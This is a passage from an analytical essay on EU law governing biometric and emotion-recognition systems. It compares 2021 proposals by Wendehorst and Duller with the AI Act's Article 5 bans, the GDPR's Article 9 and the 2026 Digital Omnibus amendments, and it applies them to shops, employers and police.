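Marshalkin set the false match rate at 1%. On the easiest set of photographs, the face recognition system missed only 0.23% of genuine pairs, while the age estimators missed between 27% and 95%. When the photographs were up to 30 years apart, the age estimators missed at least 96%. Identity checks require far greater accuracy. A US federal standard, for example, sets a maximum false match rate of 0.01% and recommends missing fewer than 5% of genuine pairs. At a false match rate of 0.01%, even the best age estimator missed 64% on the easiest set.

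These results show that nobody should use an age estimator as a passport check, but they do not rule out that it retains information about identity. Marshalkin describes the age estimators as performing at or near chance. Random guessing would miss about 99% of genuine pairs at a 1% false match rate, whereas the best age estimator, Sumsub's own, missed only 27%. When Marshalkin trained an extra component to recognise faces from that model's internal data, the misses on the easiest set fell to 2%.

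Marshalkin replies that the extra component creates a new face recognition system, and that the same reasoning would turn every ordinary photograph into biometric data, which the GDPR rejects. This is a good answer for an estimator that discards its internal data at once, but a weaker one if a company stores that data, because someone could add the extra component later. The GDPR also sets no error rate for "unique identification", so a court would still have to decide how accurate the identification must be.

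Regulators have not settled the question either. The European Data Protection Board's 2019 guidelines placed systems that only classify people, for instance by age or gender, outside Article 9, but the Board interpreted Article 9 more broadly in its later guidance on facial recognition. Britain's data protection regulator reached a similar conclusion to the 2019 guidelines on the age estimation company Yoti, but left open whether the software produced biometric data at all. In July 2025, the French regulator opposed age-estimating cameras in tobacco shops as "neither necessary nor proportionate" without deciding whether they processed biometric data. The cameras analysed every customer continuously, and the regulator opposed them even though they processed data locally without storing it. The GDPR's general principles can therefore stop a practice even when its special rules on biometric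 data do not apply.

Marshalkin's evidence should matter much less under the AI Act. As Marshalkin acknowledges, Article 3(34) does not require biometric data to identify anyone. An estimator that processes an identifiable customer's face therefore seems to meet the definition even if it is bad at recognising people. To avoid that result, a provider would have to rely on the weak argument from Recital 14 or show that the data were not personal.

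### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital laws. Marshalkin notes that the package distinguishes verification from identification but does not mention age estimation. The distinction matters for passport gates, but it would not protect the call centre's callers, because the centre's software neither verifies nor identifies anyone.

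When the Parliament backed later deadlines for parts of the AI Act in March 2026, the EU was still considering the package's data proposals, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament backs delaying AI Act deadlines for biometrics high risk applications*. The Parliament handled the changes to the AI Act separately, and Matheson's *EU Parliament approves amendments to the AI Act* reports that it gave them final approval on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions.

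## What to ban and what to restrict

A wider definition of bodily data affects which systems a law covers, but not whether anyone may use them. One slide in Wendehorst's *The Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act from a consumer policy perspective* gives three answers on whether people may use such systems. The slides present a different study from the one for the Parliament. Austria's consumer protection ministry commissioned it, according to AK EUROPA's *Trustworthy AI not without consumer protection*, and Wendehorst finished it later in 2021. The abstract of *The Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act COM (2021) 206* (2021) focuses on economic harm to consumers, such as harm from personalised pricing. The two studies share only some ideas on biometrics, so "the consumer study" here means the Austrian one.

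### Three positions in 2021

According to the slide, the Commission held that its proposal needed nothing further on biometrics because data protection law would fill the gaps. This was a reasonable argument for facial recognition by companies. Article 9 of the GDPR already makes it very hard to scan a crowd lawfully, so a second ban might have added little except another regulator.

The argument is much weaker for software that guesses a person's ethnic origin or mood, which can fall outside Article 9. In *European Artificial Intelligence Act*, a policy brief from a Freiburg think tank, Kullas and Harta (2021) wanted systems that sort people by age, ethnic origin, religion or sexual orientation to face more than a duty to inform. Even for identification, rules must be enforced, and EDRi's *Remote biometric identification*, a guide from a network of digital rights groups, describes data protection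 authorities pursuing systems that are already in use.

Others wanted wide bans. In their joint opinion 5/2021, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, called for a ban on automated recognition of people in public spaces (Moody, 2021, *European Parliament Calls for Bans on AI-based Biometric Recognition in Public Spaces*). The slide lists two consumer federations as taking the same position, the German vzbv in *Artificial intelligence needs real world regulation* (2021) and the European BEUC in *Regulating AI to protect the consumer* (2021). At a webinar AK EUROPA co-organised, Ursula Pachl of BEUC asked for a general ban on facial recognition by private users.

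The Parliament joined them in October 2021 with a non-binding resolution on AI in policing and criminal justice, which passed by 377 votes to 248, according to Computer Weekly. According to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Votes in Favor of Banning the Use of Facial Recognition*, the resolution called for limits on biometric recognition in public, a ban on police use of private facial recognition databases, and a requirement that a human make every final decision.

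Members of the Parliament gave two reasons that still make the best case for a ban. Identification systems make more mistakes about some groups, including ethnic minorities, children, women and the elderly, and the people being filmed have far less power than the people who run the systems. Someone who is wrongly matched will rarely know which database or setting caused the mistake, so a right to complain may help them little in practice, while a ban would spare them from having to prove anything.

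A wide ban also covers uses that few people object to. Glasses that tell a blind wearer when a friend is approaching recognise faces in public, and so does a search for a missing child. Wendehorst's slide has "(Exceptions?)" next to the ban, and each exception that legislators grant brings the ban closer to a system of conditions.

According to the University of Vienna, Wendehorst concluded at the presentation of the Parliament study that the EU should restrict biometric techniques and regulate them further, but not ban them. The slide describes a separate title of the law on "restricted AI practices", with a regime similar to Article 9 of the GDPR for all biometric techniques. Because Article 9 starts from a prohibition, an operator would need a legal ground, not just a posted notice, before switching on a mood detector.

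This approach fits Wendehorst and Duller's finding that most of the ethical problems come from how people use the data. If people can use the same camera to find a lost child or follow a protester, it makes sense for the law to distinguish between uses. But setting conditions on a practice can end up authorising it. EDRi wanted an explicit ban partly to stop governments from legalising these practices later. Consent, the best-known condition in Article 9, is also a poor safeguard for people who cannot really refuse.

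A ban with exceptions and a restriction with conditions can be almost the same on paper. Who writes the exceptions and whether unforeseen uses are forbidden or allowed by default matter more. If the restricted title really followed Article 9, its default was much closer to that of the wide bans than to that of the Commission's draft.

### An "alien element" among the bans

Wendehorst (2021) objected to the Commission's treatment of live identification months before the Parliament study appeared. *The Draft Artificial Intelligence Act*, a set of slides for a talk eight days after the proposal, describes the practice as "not really 'prohibited' but rather heavily regulated" and calls it "somewhat an alien element in Article 5".

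Most items in Article 5 simply banned a practice. The item on live identification also set out when the police could use it despite the ban, who had to authorise them and what national law had to contain, which are rules for a permitted activity. Two further questions in the slides were why the item covered only real-time systems and whether law enforcement was the only purpose to worry about. A separate title could address both, with rules for recorded footage and private operators as well.

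The legislators left live identification in Article 5. Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* describes police use as one of the largest obstacles in the final talks of December 2023. Some lawmakers wanted a complete ban, but the negotiators agreed to allow it under conditions. The adopted text, reproduced in *Article 5 Prohibited AI practices*, keeps the draft's three exceptions with some changes. The police may search for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, whereas the draft covered victims of any crime. They may also search for missing people of any age. A suspect's offence must carry a maximum sentence of at least four years, up from three in the draft. Each use still needs specific authorisation from a court or an independent authority whose decision is binding, according to the European Commission's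 *Recital 35*.

All this supports Wendehorst's description. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal study, divides the bans in Article 5 into absolute and relative ones. *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the treaty basis for the limits on police use of remote identification, categorisation and individual risk assessment is the EU's powers over data protection, while the other bans are based on its powers over the internal market.

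Placing live identification among the prohibitions still has some merit. As with a ban, police may not use it if their member state passes no law on it. But a title on restricted uses could have had the same default. The objection to the placement is mainly that it is unclear, since anyone who hears that the EU has banned live facial recognition by the police will be misled.

### The bans the study wanted

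According to JD Supra's *European Parliament publishes briefing*, Wendehorst and Duller wanted to add two bans to Article 5, one on total or comprehensive surveillance of people in their private or working lives and one on infringements of mental privacy and integrity.

The ban on total surveillance had a longer history than the others. Wendehorst recalled that the European Law Institute had already put total surveillance on a blacklist of unfair practices that it sent to the Commission in 2020. The ban addresses a problem that rules on single systems can miss. A warehouse might track a worker's location through a badge, log keystrokes, film the aisles and analyse the worker's voice on the radio. Each system might be lawful alone, but together they monitor the worker for the whole shift. It is hard to decide how much surveillance is "comprehensive", and who breaks the law when four suppliers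 have each sold one part. The employer is the obvious answer to the second question, since only the employer combines the systems.

Mental privacy is roughly a person's control over who learns what they think and feel. Mental integrity is freedom from interference with the mind itself. Both matter most for devices that read or stimulate the brain, such as the brain-computer interfaces that Wendehorst and Duller examined.

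But if inferring fear from a face infringes mental privacy, the ban would cover much of the emotion recognition that the study wanted to allow under conditions. The consumer study used narrower wording, a ban on "certain processing of brain data". That distinction is clearer but questionable, because it gives feelings inferred with a headset more protection than feelings inferred with a camera.

Concern about brain data has grown since the 2021 study. heise online's *No to black mirror fantasies* reports on a working paper by the Berlin Group, an international group of data protection experts. The paper calls for a particularly strict framework based on human rights. Germany's federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, expected that devices that collect such data could soon reach a mass market beyond medicine.

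Wendehorst and Duller also expected the list of bans to go out of date. They proposed that the Commission review and update it periodically, potentially under the Parliament's supervision. The Commission could then respond to a new practice without reopening the whole law. But a ban can end a line of business or policing, which is a good reason to leave the decision to an elected parliament and national governments.

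### Restricted practices and consent

As JD Supra reports it, the new title was to have four parts:

1. Rules on live remote biometric identification, including by the police, and possibly on other kinds of live remote identification.
2. Limits on when anyone may use other biometric identification systems, emotion recognition and categorisation, combined with the duties to inform people.
3. A rule on decisions that rest on biometric techniques.
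4. Possible limits on the inferences that anyone may draw from bodily data.

The words "other kinds" in the first part are important because a law about biometrics alone would miss systems that track people through a city by their phone signals. Such systems can do much the same as those that track faces.

The third and fourth parts would apply at different stages. A limit on inferences could stop an insurer from estimating a customer's honesty, while a rule on decisions could allow the estimate but prevent the insurer from refusing a claim on that basis alone.

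Where an operator relied on consent, Wendehorst and Duller wanted people to give or withdraw it through an independent software tool, possibly run by one of the data-sharing services that the EU was then regulating in the Data Governance Act. The software would pass each choice on to every recipient of the data, and the recipients' systems would erase the data automatically if required. For example, if a gym used face recognition to admit members and shared their templates with a software supplier and a security firm, a member could withdraw consent once instead of contacting all three companies.

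This would work well for people who have an account with a provider, but it would do little for passers-by. To respect a passer-by's refusal, the operator of a street camera would first have to identify the person who had refused, perhaps by recognising their face.

### What the AI Act adopted

The table compares these proposals with the AI Act as amended in 2026. All the proposals come from the Parliament study except the one on other laws, which comes from the consumer study.

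| Proposal in 2021 | AI Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban total surveillance | No such ban; Article 5(1)(e) forbids untargeted scraping of faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases | Much narrower |
| Ban infringements of mental privacy and integrity | No such ban; Article 5(1)(f) forbids emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Narrower |
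| Let the Commission update the bans | Article 112 requires a yearly review; only new legislation can change the list | Weaker |
| State that other laws may also forbid a practice | Article 5(8) does so | Adopted |
| Treat live identification as a restricted practice for all users | Article 5(1)(h) bans it for the police with exceptions; Annex III, point 1 makes it high-risk for others | Not adopted |
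| Limit the use of other biometric systems | High-risk duties under Annex III, point 1; notice under Article 50(3); authorisation for some police searches of recorded footage under Article 26(10) | Partly adopted |
| Limit biometric inferences | Article 5(1)(g) forbids categorising people by biometrics to infer certain sensitive traits | Partly adopted |
| Automate consent | No provision | Not adopted |

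The AI Act is stricter than the study in three places. Wendehorst and Duller would have put conditions on emotion recognition and categorisation, whereas the AI Act bans some uses of both. The Act also bans scraping faces, a ban that is not among the study's main recommendations.

Elsewhere the AI Act does less than the study recommended. The biggest difference is that the study proposed limiting the purposes these systems may be used for. The Act's high-risk duties cover only how well a provider builds a system and how carefully an operator runs it. Outside workplaces and schools, a company can therefore sell a well-documented emotion detector for almost any purpose that other laws permit.

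The yearly review has already contributed to one change. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, refers to the review when explaining new bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Parliament and Council added these bans by ordinary legislation, about eight months after the Commission proposed the package. So the list of bans can change fairly quickly without the power that Wendehorst and Duller wanted to give the Commission, at least when a suitable bill is already under way.

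### A shop and its barred customers

The EU AI Act's ban on live identification would not stop a supermarket from comparing every visitor's face with photographs of 50 people it has barred for stealing. *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, a guide to Article 5, lists four elements of the ban: real-time, remote, in a public space and for law enforcement. The supermarket meets the first three but is not the police. The ban on scraping would not apply either if the supermarket took the 50 photographs itself.

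That leaves the GDPR, whose Article 9 the AI Act expressly preserves for such cases. The shop would need either explicit consent, which a thief is unlikely to give, or a suitable national law. In most countries the system would probably be unlawful, as one would expect from the Commission's position. The wide bans would also prohibit it, and would make this clearer to shop owners.

The proposed title on restricted uses would have changed less for a shop than one might expect, because it is modelled on the article that already applies. Its main addition would have been the rule on decisions. If 3,000 people visit each day and the software wrongly matches one in 1,000, the shop will stop three innocent customers a day. A rule could require a guard to check the match before asking anyone to leave.

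### An employer and its applicants

An employer might film job interviews and score each applicant's enthusiasm from face and voice. The 2021 proposal for the AI Act classed such a system as high-risk and allowed employers to use it if it met the requirements. The final Act bans it. Under the Commission's guidelines of February 2025, "the workplace" in Article 5(1)(f) includes recruitment, so the ban covers applicants as well as employees.

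The ban is better here than the title on restricted uses. An applicant who needs the job will agree to almost anything, so consent offers little protection, and a tool for managing consent only makes it easier to give in. Wendehorst and Duller could have reached the same result through their limits on inferences, but their scheme included those limits only as a possibility. EPIC, an American privacy organisation, considers these systems categorically flawed because outward signs probably cannot reveal what a person feels. That argument would support a ban outside work too.

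Limiting the ban to work and education has some odd results. A call centre may not use software to detect anger in its agents' voices, but it may use the same software on its customers as long as it tells them. The usual defence is that an employer has more power over its agents than over callers. This is often true, but less so when the employer is an insurer and the caller is claiming for a house fire.

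### Interpretation, enforcement and dates

The biometric bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The Commission's guidelines followed two days later, and Freshfields (2025), a law firm, regards them as a sign of how the Commission intends to coordinate enforcement. But when the Dutch data protection authority consulted on the emotion recognition ban, respondents found the guidelines too vague about which systems are banned, according to BABL AI's *Dutch Regulators Call for Clarity on AI Emotion Recognition Ban*. Some were unsure about systems that infer emotion from heart rate or pupil size.

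Penalties became available on 2 August 2025, and enforcement of the rules that then applied began a year later, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. National authorities do most of the enforcement, but under the 2026 amendments the Commission's AI Office alone supervises most systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model. If the employer bought its interview software from such a provider, the AI Office would deal with the provider and a national authority with the employer. Article 50(3)'s duty to tell people about emotion recognition or categorisation has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act* now lists nine prohibited practices, and the newest ban, on sexual images, took effect on 2 December 2026.

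The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties for the uses in Annex III, including all the biometric ones, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The legislators blamed late technical standards and slow preparation by national governments. According to the European Parliament, by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

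Under the text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system that was on the market or in service before December 2027 is subject to the duties only if its design later changes significantly. A supermarket that installs its cameras in November 2027 could avoid the duties for years, although the GDPR would apply from the first day.

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires police to request authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, when they use a system to search recorded footage for a particular suspect or convicted person. This rule takes effect with the other high-risk duties in December 2027. A police force that already has a system by then may have until 2 August 2030 to comply, because that is the final deadline for systems intended for public authorities.
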